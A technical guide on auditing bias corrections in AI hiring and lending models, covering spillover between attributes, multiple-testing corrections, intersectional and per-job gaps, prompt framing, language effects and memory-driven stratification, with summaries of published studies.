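A second model can check a decision without anyone recording the applicant's group, but it may share the first model's bias. If one model favours group A by 0.8 and another by 0.6, averaging their scores still leaves a bias of 0.7. Averaging cancels the biases only if the models favour opposite groups. Arcuschin and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested were biased in the same direction on gender and race.

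A second model that reviews the first model's answers can also add its own preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even with controls for quality. The effect was strongest against human-written résumés, where their measure of self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. An applicant who used the same model as the reviewer could therefore gain an unfair advantage. The experiment didn't test second-model review directly, so an operator should audit the two models together before relying on this method.

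### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

A human reviewer can notice facts that the model missed, but a biased recommendation can also bias the reviewer. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants who avoided him had to choose more candidates from one group than from the other.

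The table shows how often participants chose both White candidates and only one from the other group, according to a statistical model fitted to 1,526 trials.

| Simulated AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
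| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, the rate of participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the rate of the recommendations. When the bias was extreme, participants resisted slightly but still mostly followed it. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became 44.6 points less likely to choose mostly White candidates.

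Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make people choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training as a safeguard.

The experiment probably overstates how far a careful recruiter would follow a model. The qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, which suggests that some weren't paying much attention. The experiment still shows why reviewers would struggle to notice the bias. Each recommended candidate is qualified, so no single recommendation looks wrong, and the bias is visible only across many decisions.

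*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They chose between pairs of applicants and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. Some had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The AI was a conventional statistical model trained on real applicants' performance, not a language model.

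These professionals followed the AI much less closely. Even when its output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce their bias on nationality.

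The two experiments differ on how much people rely on AI, but in both, a biased recommendation shifted the final decisions in the direction of its bias. The second also shows that reviewers can bring back a bias that the model doesn't have. An operator who has debiased a model should therefore audit both the model's answers and the decisions people make with it.

Results from a real recruitment platform are more favourable to human judgment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Recruiters who search for themselves don't start from a model's recommendation, so this is consistent with the experiments. It suggests having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the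 model's answer.

Giving people more freedom to overrule a model doesn't always improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's results tended to end up with worse hires. The review recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see a prediction, with and without the evidence behind it, and checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others. If reviewers overturn rejections of White applicants more often than those of equally qualified Black applicants, the final decisions will be unequal even if the model has no acceptance gap.

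## Checking whether bias has moved to other groups

Debiasing a model on one attribute can increase or reduce its bias on others, an effect called spillover. For example, training on swapped cases lowered Llama-2's stereotype score for gender but raised its score for race. An audit that measures only the targeted attribute will miss spillover in either direction.

### A table of targets and side effects

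The auditor makes a table with a row for each debiased attribute and a column for each measured attribute. For each measured attribute, the auditor runs pairs of files that differ only in that attribute through the model, before and after each correction. The diagonal cells show whether a correction worked on its target attribute, and the other cells show whether it changed bias on other attributes.

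In an invented case, an employer is considering one edit for gender and another for age. A positive gender gap favours women, and a positive age gap favours applicants under 40. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Version | Gender gap | Age gap | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| Original model, run again | 5.7 | 2.3 | 40% |
| Gender edit | 1 | 5 | 41% |
| Age edit | 6 | 0 | 40% |

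The gender edit cut the gender gap from 6 points to 1, but the age gap rose from 2 to 5. The average of the two gaps fell from 4 to 3, so a single fairness score based on that average would improve even though older applicants are now worse off. The employer could try both edits together, but the combination needs to be tested and reported in its own row because its effect may not equal the sum of the two separate effects.

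The auditor should test the change in each cell directly. Each pair scores 1 if the model accepts only the younger version, −1 if it accepts only the older one, and 0 otherwise. The change in the gap is the average of each pair's score after the edit minus its score before. With 1,000 pairs and flip rates of 6% and 7%, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 points on each side of the 3-point rise, even if the two audits are treated as independent. Comparing only which gaps were significant is a mistake, because a change of just 0.2 points, from 1.4 to 1.6, might take a gap from narrowly missing significance to narrowly reaching it.

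An edit that moves more applicants close to the cut-off can also look like spillover, because an unchanged bias on age will then flip more decisions. This is why the table includes the acceptance rate. Ordinary variation between runs can look like spillover too. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) added demographic cues to CVs and found that GPT-6 Luna's shortlists changed about as much as they did when the model was run again. GPT-6.1 Sol's changed even less.

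Rerunning a system doesn't reveal every problem. Laya, another system in the same test, gave identical answers when run again, but small changes to the CVs moved nearly all candidates down one or two ranks, including those in the reference groups. Comparing each altered CV with the original would make this look like bias against every group. A paired audit avoids this mistake because it compares the altered versions with each other.

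### False alarms in a large table

An auditor who tests ten cells with no real change, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A table with four attributes has twelve off-diagonal cells, which raises the chance to 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve cells, a change counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are related. However, the auditor needs about 75% more pairs to have the same chance of detecting a given change.

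The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at or below its limit of 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank, and flags that cell and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Only the first three are below their limits of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the method flags three cells. Bonferroni would flag one, and no correction would flag five. When the tests are independent, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells at or below 5%.

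The less strict method is a sensible first screen for spillover because a false alarm leads to a retest on new files, whereas a missed change can keep applicants from getting jobs. The auditor should also report intervals for the unflagged cells, since a cell may go unflagged only because it has too few pairs.

### Spillover in stereotype scores

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* filled in such a table for ten models with one to seven billion parameters. The attributes were gender, race, religion and profession, and the study tested four methods:

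- a prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes
- BiasEdit, which changes selected weights
- "logit steering", which, despite its name, projects the attribute's direction out of the activations at the second-to-last layer
- "activation patching", which does the same at the last five layers

That made 160 combinations of model, method and target. Each was scored on all four attributes, which gave 160 checks on the target and 480 checks for spillover. Scores on the target improved significantly in about 33 of the 160 checks (20.6%), while scores on other attributes worsened significantly in about 151 of the 480 (31.5%). If nothing had changed, chance would have produced about 12 significant declines among the 480 at the 5% level.

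A worse score doesn't necessarily mean more bias, though. The study used StereoSet's combined score:

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S)/50

L is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If L falls to 86 and S stays the same, the score falls by 3.2 points even though the model is no more biased.

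The averages suggest that much of the decline was damage of this kind. Edits aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20, but edits aimed at profession lowered the profession score by almost as much, 3.16. A shift of bias from race to profession would not explain why the edits aimed at profession did about the same harm there. L also fell in seven of the ten models, generally more in the smaller ones.

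The stereotype score S is a clearer measure of bias on its own. It fell on the target attribute in about half of all runs: 72.5% with BiasEdit, 45% with prompts, 42.5% with activation patching and 35% with logit steering. The study counted every fall as a success, even one that took S below the ideal score of 50. In many runs where S fell on the target attribute, it rose on another.

Some spillovers were beneficial, but the study doesn't report how often. The three largest all came from BiasEdit. L also rose in two of them but fell by more than 20% in the third. Religion had both the largest beneficial spillovers and the largest harmful ones, which the study interprets as a sign that models link religion closely with other attributes. A simpler explanation is that the test had only 78 examples on religion, compared with 976 on race, so each religion example moved S by 1.3 points.

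All of these results measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, so they don't show how often closing a gender gap in hiring opens an age gap. Evidence from conventional classifiers, which make predictions about people, suggests the problem could be common. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that improving fairness on one attribute reduced it on others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%.

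### Gender training and ambiguous questions

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* applied DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, to three models using 3,847 BBQ questions about gender. Accuracy rose on every attribute other than gender in all three models, by an average of 13.0 points in Mistral 7B, 5.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The results look different when ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", are separated from questions whose text contains the answer. Each cell in the table shows the change in accuracy on ambiguous questions, followed by the change on the others, in percentage points.

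| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | −11.0 / +25.1 | −14.3 / +20.3 | −2.4 / +8.8 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 / +33.2 | −5.6 / +12.6 | −2.1 / +7.4 |
| Disability | +2.2 / +26.7 | −4.0 / +9.1 | +4.2 / +4.9 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 / +25.5 | +11.6 / +3.5 | +1.5 / +1.3 |

The decline on physical appearance is the best supported, with p-values below 0.001 in all three models. The declines on sexual orientation and disability were significant only in Llama, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.011. The study tested nine untargeted attributes in each of three models, for a total of 27 tests, and describes no correction for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0019, and only the results on physical appearance would remain significant.

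Some of the p-values for Qwen are also impossible. One is above 1, and the one for sexual orientation is exactly 1.00 even though the model lost a net nine correct answers out of 432, so the lack of significance for that category means little.

Lower accuracy on ambiguous questions doesn't always mean more bias. Suppose a model names a person in 10 of 100 ambiguous questions, and picks the stereotyped person 8 times. After training, it names a person in 20 and picks the stereotyped person 10 times. Its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, but it now picks the stereotyped person and the other person equally often. Naming someone more often would lower accuracy on ambiguous questions and raise it on the others, which is the pattern for physical appearance in all three models. It can't fully explain the results for race, where accuracy improved on both kinds of question.

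BBQ's own bias score can mislead in the other direction. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that on ambiguous questions it is a product:

score = share of questions answered with a person × lean towards the stereotype in those answers

The lean is 0 if the answers split evenly and 1 if they all follow the stereotype. A model that answers less often gets a better score even if its lean stays the same.

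Steering lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's bias score in all eleven BBQ categories. On religion the score hardly moved, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions answered with a person fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by that share gives the lean among answers that named a person, which rose from about 0.09 to 0.15. In a six-category test of questions whose text contains the answer, steering changed 20.8% of 1,500 responses to "unknown", which is wrong there. Steering didn't change Llama 3.2 3B's score on ambiguous questions, but it reduced the model's stereotyped lean on the other questions in all six categories tested. An auditor therefore has to measure how often each model answers separately from which way its answers lean.

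### Why debiasing one attribute might affect another

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* attributes spillover to entanglement. Training text often discusses religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and occupations, so a model may represent these attributes in overlapping directions. Removing one direction would then disturb the others. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure the overlap.

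Erasing a gender direction could widen an age gap if the gender and age signals overlap. Suppose a model favours women, and older applicants' activations lie towards the female side of its gender direction. This adds 0.3 to their margins for a yes, while the rest of the age signal subtracts 0.5, leaving a net disadvantage of 0.2. Erasing the gender direction removes the 0.3, so the disadvantage grows to 0.5. If older applicants instead lay equally far towards the male side, erasure would shrink their disadvantage from 0.8 to 0.5. Overlap alone is therefore not enough to predict whether erasure will widen or narrow the age gap.

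A good test would measure the overlap between attributes, predict the sign and size of each off-diagonal cell, and compare the results with edits along random directions. The existing experiments cover only parts of this:

- *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) found that a race vector from one prediction task reduced racial bias in another in most settings. This supports a representation of race shared between tasks, not one shared between race and other attributes.
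- Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, calculated eight steering vectors for Mistral 7B, one per attribute. They tested each on its own attribute and left effects on the others to future work, so they filled in only the diagonal.
- *CogBias* (2026) filled in a whole table, but for four families of cognitive bias, such as errors of judgment. Directions from one family worked almost as well on the others. However, directions at right angles to the learned ones had effects that didn't differ significantly from theirs, so the transfer may have come from disturbing the model in general.

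Other results suggest that steering changes the model's general behaviour. Li and colleagues found that their steering direction was almost at right angles to the one that most affects the choice between stereotyped and opposite answers. It mainly changed how likely Qwen was to answer at all, which would move the scores for every attribute even if the model represented each one separately. A random direction of the same length had no effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain their result. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. These studies support a change in general behaviour better than they support an overlap between the directions for different groups, and that overlap still needs a direct test.

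Uneven training data could also cause spillover. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates, but it also increased the penalty for disabled candidates. At the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, post-training changed the contribution of gender to the decision by +0.27, race by +0.44 and disability by −0.08.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Baidu's Ernie 4.5. In its regression of hiring decisions, the coefficients for Black and female applicants were both 0.03 in the base model and 0.00 after post-training, while the coefficient for applicants over 40 went from 0.00 to −0.02. Both studies measured decisions, but they compared models with and without ordinary post-training. They show that biases on different attributes can move in different directions during the same training, but not that reducing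 one bias caused the change in another.

### Intersections of groups

Even a table with no gaps can hide unequal treatment of people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a model judges equal numbers of equally qualified applicants and accepts them at these rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 40% |
| White | 40% | 60% |

The model accepts 50% of Black applicants, White applicants, women and men. The race and gender gaps are both zero, but the acceptance rates for Black men and White women are each 20 points lower than those for Black women and White men.

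To find this, the auditor calculates the race gap separately for women and for men. Here the gap is +20 points for women and −20 for men, so the interaction, which is the difference between them, is 40 points. Estimating an interaction as precisely as the overall race gap takes about four times as many résumés, because the interaction is the difference between two noisy gaps instead of their average. A small audit that finds no significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

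In a large audit, Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between any two of gender, race and disability, so the effects multiply. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, so they would choose Black women about 22% more often than White men, and disabled Black women about 14% more often. Looking only at the separate gaps would understate the largest difference between applicants.

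### Gaps within single positions

Pooling decisions from different jobs can also hide a gap. Opposite gaps can cancel, as in the earlier engineering and accounting example, but pooling can hide a gap even when the same group is favored in every job. Suppose an employer has ten positions, each with the same number of applicants from each group, and accepts 60% of White applicants for every position. It accepts 56% of Black applicants for nine of the positions and 36% for the tenth. The pooled acceptance rates are 60% and 54%, a ratio of 0.9, while the ratio for the tenth position is 0.6.

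Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this problem in real decisions by the hiring vendor pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

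They used the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that indicates adverse impact when a group's acceptance rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, so the system passes when results for all positions are pooled.

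The results for individual positions were much worse. The table shows how many positions had adverse impact before and after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, counting only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
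| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The positions that remained after correction received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. According to the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to such positions, though Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives this share as 26%. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

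Grouping positions by occupation mostly hid the adverse impact in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 limit, although 16.7% of the positions had adverse impact after correction. Only architecture and engineering had a combined ratio below the limit. A language-model audit by occupation, like the one in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, could therefore miss a gap in a particular job.

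Combining race with gender revealed adverse impact that an audit by gender alone would have mostly missed. The gender comparison found adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%. But 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own combination of race and gender. These shares are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the rule compares each group with the most successful one, and the highest success rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones.

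Pymetrics had tried to debias each classifier before using it. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how the company checked each game measurement for differences by age, gender and race, using data from several customers. Those checks may have missed gaps that arose only among applicants for a particular job, although Bommasani and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

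The study also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it shows that the equal-acceptance target wasn't met, but not that equally qualified people got different answers. About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to one of the four groups, so the true extent of adverse impact is uncertain, though Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to be underestimates.

Even so, pooled and separate results can differ with any type of model. Someone who uses one language model to screen for many jobs should fill in the spillover table separately for each job with enough cases. Bommasani and colleagues warn that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from several employers, which would hide gaps that separate results would show.

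A table of groups also can't show whether the same individuals are rejected every time. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The people who are always rejected may not share a race, gender or age group. An auditor can look for them by running the same files through every position and counting how many the model always rejects.

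## Checking whether the correction holds in realistic and repeated use

A correction can pass an audit and then fail in use because the conditions have changed. For example, anti-bias instructions seemed to remove gaps when the prompt was short, but adding an employer's details brought the gaps back. Rewording the question, switching to another language or using a different evaluator can also change the result. A model that is given the outcomes of its earlier decisions can develop a bias it didn't have during the audit.

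### Asking the opposite question

A lender can ask a model whether to approve a loan or whether to refuse it, and the applicant's demographic group shouldn't affect the decision either way. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested this in *DEFRAME* using yes-or-no scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. A language model wrote an opposite version of each question, so that a yes helped the person in one version and hurt them in the other. The resulting 18,900 prompts all stated the person's gender and race.

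For each wording, they calculated Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination score for the favourable answer, with men as the baseline for gender. They then compared the two wordings:

framing disparity = score with the positive wording − score with the negative wording

A positive score means that the model favoured the group over men.

| Model | Group | Positive wording | Negative wording | Average |
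|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Women | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Women | 0.090 | −0.694 | −0.302 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-binary people | 0.244 | 0.299 | 0.272 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Non-binary people | 0.215 | −0.247 | −0.016 |

With Qwen, if a man has a 50% chance of a good outcome, an otherwise identical woman has a 52% chance under the positive wording and a 33% chance under the negative one. In three of the eight models tested, the wording determined whether women or men had the advantage.

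Gemma's average is close to zero only because two opposite biases cancel, and these may both come from a tendency to say yes more often about non-binary people. Under the negative wording, no is the favourable answer, so a score of −0.247 means that Gemma was more likely to say yes about them. It leaned towards yes by about the same amount under both wordings, which helped non-binary people under the positive wording and harmed them under the negative one. If a lender measured the bias with the positive wording and subtracted 0.215 from the log-odds of a good outcome for non-binary applicants, the bias would disappear under that wording but grow from −0.247 to −0.462 under the negative one.

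Lim and colleagues also tested several earlier debiasing prompts. All of them reduced the framing disparity on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes, but they sometimes reduced and sometimes increased it on the yes-or-no decisions.

The average bias score can mislead. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its own answers to BBQ questions about gender, its average score fell from 4.8 to 0.3, but the gap between its scores on positive and negative questions grew from 3.9 to 5.1. These figures imply a score of about −2.3 on the positive questions and 2.8 on the negative ones.

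Lim and colleagues' method, DeFrame, has the model answer the question, rewrite the question with the opposite wording, write a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise its answer. Across the eight models, DeFrame cut the average BBQ bias by 93% and the framing disparity by 92%. It also reduced both measures on the yes-or-no decisions more consistently than the earlier prompts did. It takes four model calls per question, and the main tests covered only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

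An employer that always asks the same question can avoid the problem by fixing the wording and auditing it. DeFrame would be more useful where staff type their own questions, because nobody can audit every version in advance.

### Switching language or task

A Dutch employer might buy a system that its vendor has tested only in English. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, compared English and Dutch in a project with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. They removed American references from Tamkin and colleagues' 70 scenarios, translated the scenarios into Dutch, and varied each person's age, gender and background. They recorded how likely GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were to say yes.

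In many scenarios, GPT-4o gave a near-certain answer whoever the person was, so the table covers only scenarios where its average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95%. The gap is the difference between the most and least favoured backgrounds, in percentage points.

| Language | Signal | Most favoured | Least favoured | Gap | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Stated | African-American | Turkish | 10.2 | 18 |
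| Dutch | Stated | African-American | European-American | 19.5 | 10 |
| English | Name only | Moroccan | European-American | 3.1 | 18 |
| Dutch | Name only | Mexican | Dutch | 9.0 | 17 |

The gaps were larger in Dutch, but the two languages had different sets of uncertain scenarios, and that may explain much of the difference. Across all 70 scenarios with stated backgrounds, the gap between African-American and European-American people was 2.5 points in English and 3.7 in Dutch.

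The least favoured group changed with the language, which is a bigger problem for a correction. An employer who audited names in English and raised the scores of people with European-American names would not help people with Dutch names, who were worst off in Dutch. The gaps also varied by subject. In financial decisions, the average gap across models and languages was 5.3 points for background and 5.4 for gender, compared with 3.1 and 2.1 in the whole dataset. A lender should therefore test loan decisions specifically, because an average over many subjects could understate the bias.

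Huijzer and Chen also tried several anti-bias instructions. The best one combined rules on equal treatment, the role of an unbiased expert, and step-by-step guidance. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. Across all the instructions, the average reduction was 15% when the prompt stated the person's group and 9% when it only gave a name. A test with stated groups could therefore overestimate how much an instruction helps in a system that is given only names.

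The same models showed almost no bias when they summarised the scenarios. Software masked any words in the summaries that revealed the person's group, and the models then made the decision from the masked text. Only one of 64 comparisons was significant (GPT-3.5 favoured 25-year-olds in English), and chance alone would produce about three. A vendor could therefore show that its model writes even-handed summaries even though it makes biased decisions.

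This result doesn't show that summarising a file first would remove the bias. The masking was itself a form of blinding, and the original texts averaged only 120 words, so the models had little to leave out. A long résumé gives a summariser more chances to treat groups differently, and in *Bias in the Tails* the name shifted some individual candidates' scores.

### Using a different evaluator

Some debiasing systems generate several rewrites of a text and use another model to choose the fairest. That model's score can't also prove that the rewriting worked, because the system keeps only rewrites that improve the score.

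Suppose a judge rates the disparity in each of 300 pairs of texts as 2. A rewriter then makes changes that don't affect the disparity, but the judge's second ratings vary at random, with 100 pairs each getting 1, 2 and 3. The system keeps the 100 rewrites rated 1 and reverts to the original texts for the other 200 pairs. The average rating falls from 2 to 1.67, although the disparity hasn't changed. Having the same judge rate the final texts again would remove this random error, but a different evaluator is needed to check whether the judge consistently prefers a style that has little to do with fairness.

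*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) used separate models to revise and evaluate climate-change messages that language models had written for particular audiences. The messages formed 660 pairs that differed by gender and 1,980 that differed by age group. One model rewrote the messages and a second selected rewrites. A third, Gemma 4, scored each final pair from 0 to 3 for differences in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth. It was not given the intended audiences or told which messages had changed. A fourth model, Olmo 3.1, repeated the ratings.

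One set of tests tried to reduce gaps in the Persuasion Bias Index, a formula that scores a message on its agency, certainty and commands. Rule-based word changes cut the average index gap between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309. But the average disparity in the four ratings rose by 0.053 when Gemma rated the messages and by 0.063 when Olmo did. Two other methods aimed at the index also reduced the index gap but increased the rated disparity, for both gender and age and with both evaluators.

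The index leaves out warmth, which may be part of the reason. The original messages for women used warmer words, and making two messages equally forceful doesn't make them equally warm.

The improvement only partly carried over when the second model selected the rewrites. One policy always rewrote the message with the lower index and kept the rewrite only if the selecting model rated the pair as more similar. Gemma's average disparity rating fell by 0.016 for age and by 0.010 for gender, though the 95% interval for gender just included zero. Olmo's average rating for gender fell clearly, by 0.028. These changes are tiny on a three-point scale. The two models' ratings of individual pairs often differed, and Olmo's were up to 0.78 points higher on average, so the ratings before and after a correction have to come from the same evaluator.

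Islam's study concerns messages. With decisions, an employer can count acceptances directly and doesn't need a model to judge whether two of them differ. But choosing a correction by its measured gap creates the same selection problem. Suppose an engineer tries 20 instructions, each of which leaves a true gap of 4 points, and audits each on 1,000 pairs with a 6% flip rate. If the random errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will average about 2.6 points. The engineer needs to test the chosen instruction on new pairs to get an unbiased estimate of its gap.

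### When decisions depend on earlier results

A paired audit gives the model each file in a fresh conversation, but an AI agent that hires people over several months may keep a record of whom it chose and how they performed. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how such a record affects later choices. The study, by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

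Each model acted as a hiring consultant in an invented city and filled 40 openings. The jobs were of four types, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. Every opening had one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the model had no other information about them. After each choice, it was told whether the person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this. Each model completed this task 30 times with each type of prompt.

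The stratification index measures how far the groups end up in different types of job:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

A group's entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of its jobs of each type. It is 2 if the group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they are all of one type. The index is therefore 0 when every group's jobs are spread evenly and 2 when each group does only one type of work. It would be 1 if each group split its jobs equally between two types.

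| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answer only | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

This can happen if a model simply hires a Tufa doctor and keeps choosing Tufa applicants for that type of job until one fails. Each hire has a 90% chance of success and there are ten openings of each type, so the Tufa have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting all ten, which requires the first nine hires to succeed. The mistake wouldn't show in the model's results, because the expected number of successes is 36 out of 40 whichever groups it hires.

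The jobs each group ended up in usually changed from game to game, so most of the bias arose during the game rather than from training. An audit that pooled many games might find no overall gap, even though each invented city was highly segregated. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, because when it answered without reasoning, its assignments varied less between games than other models' did. The groups' names, or their fixed order in the prompt, may therefore explain part of its high score.

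Newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, and models with better BBQ scores tended to do worse in the hiring game. According to Tech Brew, the trend continued in tests that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Of the many remedies Wu and colleagues tried, asking the models to reason first usually reduced the index a little, but often not significantly. Making the models' choices more random had no significant effect in three of four models. Lowering the success rate to 10% made the models try more groups, but only two combinations of model and prompt then stratified less than random assignment. One was GPT-4o answering without reasoning, and its index rose back to 0.82 when each job had a more realistic success rate.

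Asking the models to be fair, telling them to value equality, or describing the city as valuing diversity helped in some cases. A bonus for variety worked by far the best. On top of the point for a successful hire, the model earned 1/(1 + n), where n was the number of people it had already hired from that group for that type of job. A second Tufa doctor was worth an expected 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points, while a first Aima doctor was worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would.

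But the bonus works by making group membership a reason to hire someone, which conflicts with the same-decision target and could be unlawful in real hiring. It can also lower the number of successful hires when applicants from different groups differ in qualifications such as education.

The game is also much simpler than real recruitment. The models knew only each candidate's group, and they learned the result of every hire immediately. In a similar test on resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, though the index stayed around 0.7 for Claude and Gemini. Less relevant details, hair colour and the shape of a tattoo, lowered it by 0.42. Real résumés contain far more relevant information, so the effect may be weaker there.

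In another version, the groups really did differ, with success rates from 75% to 90% in each type of job. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a type of job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 80 rounds didn't help. The models may not have explored badly, because reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes about 100 hires from each group, so even a perfect strategy would have produced many wrong answers. But a model's conclusions about groups from a few dozen hires are little better than guesses.

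An employer can prevent this kind of learning by having the model judge each applicant in a new conversation with no record of earlier hires. If the system needs a memory, the auditor should test it with invented histories. One history might contain three successful hires from group A, and another might contain the same three hires with names from group B. If the next applicant's result depends on which history the model was given, the model is judging that person by how other members of the group performed.

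### Deciding whether to accept a correction

An employer can combine these checks in one acceptance procedure:

1. Before the test, set a margin, which is the largest acceptable gap in either direction. Also set limits on changes in accuracy and in the overall acceptance rate.
2. Test the complete system on realistic cases that nobody used to choose or tune the correction. Cover every wording, language and type of job that the system will handle.
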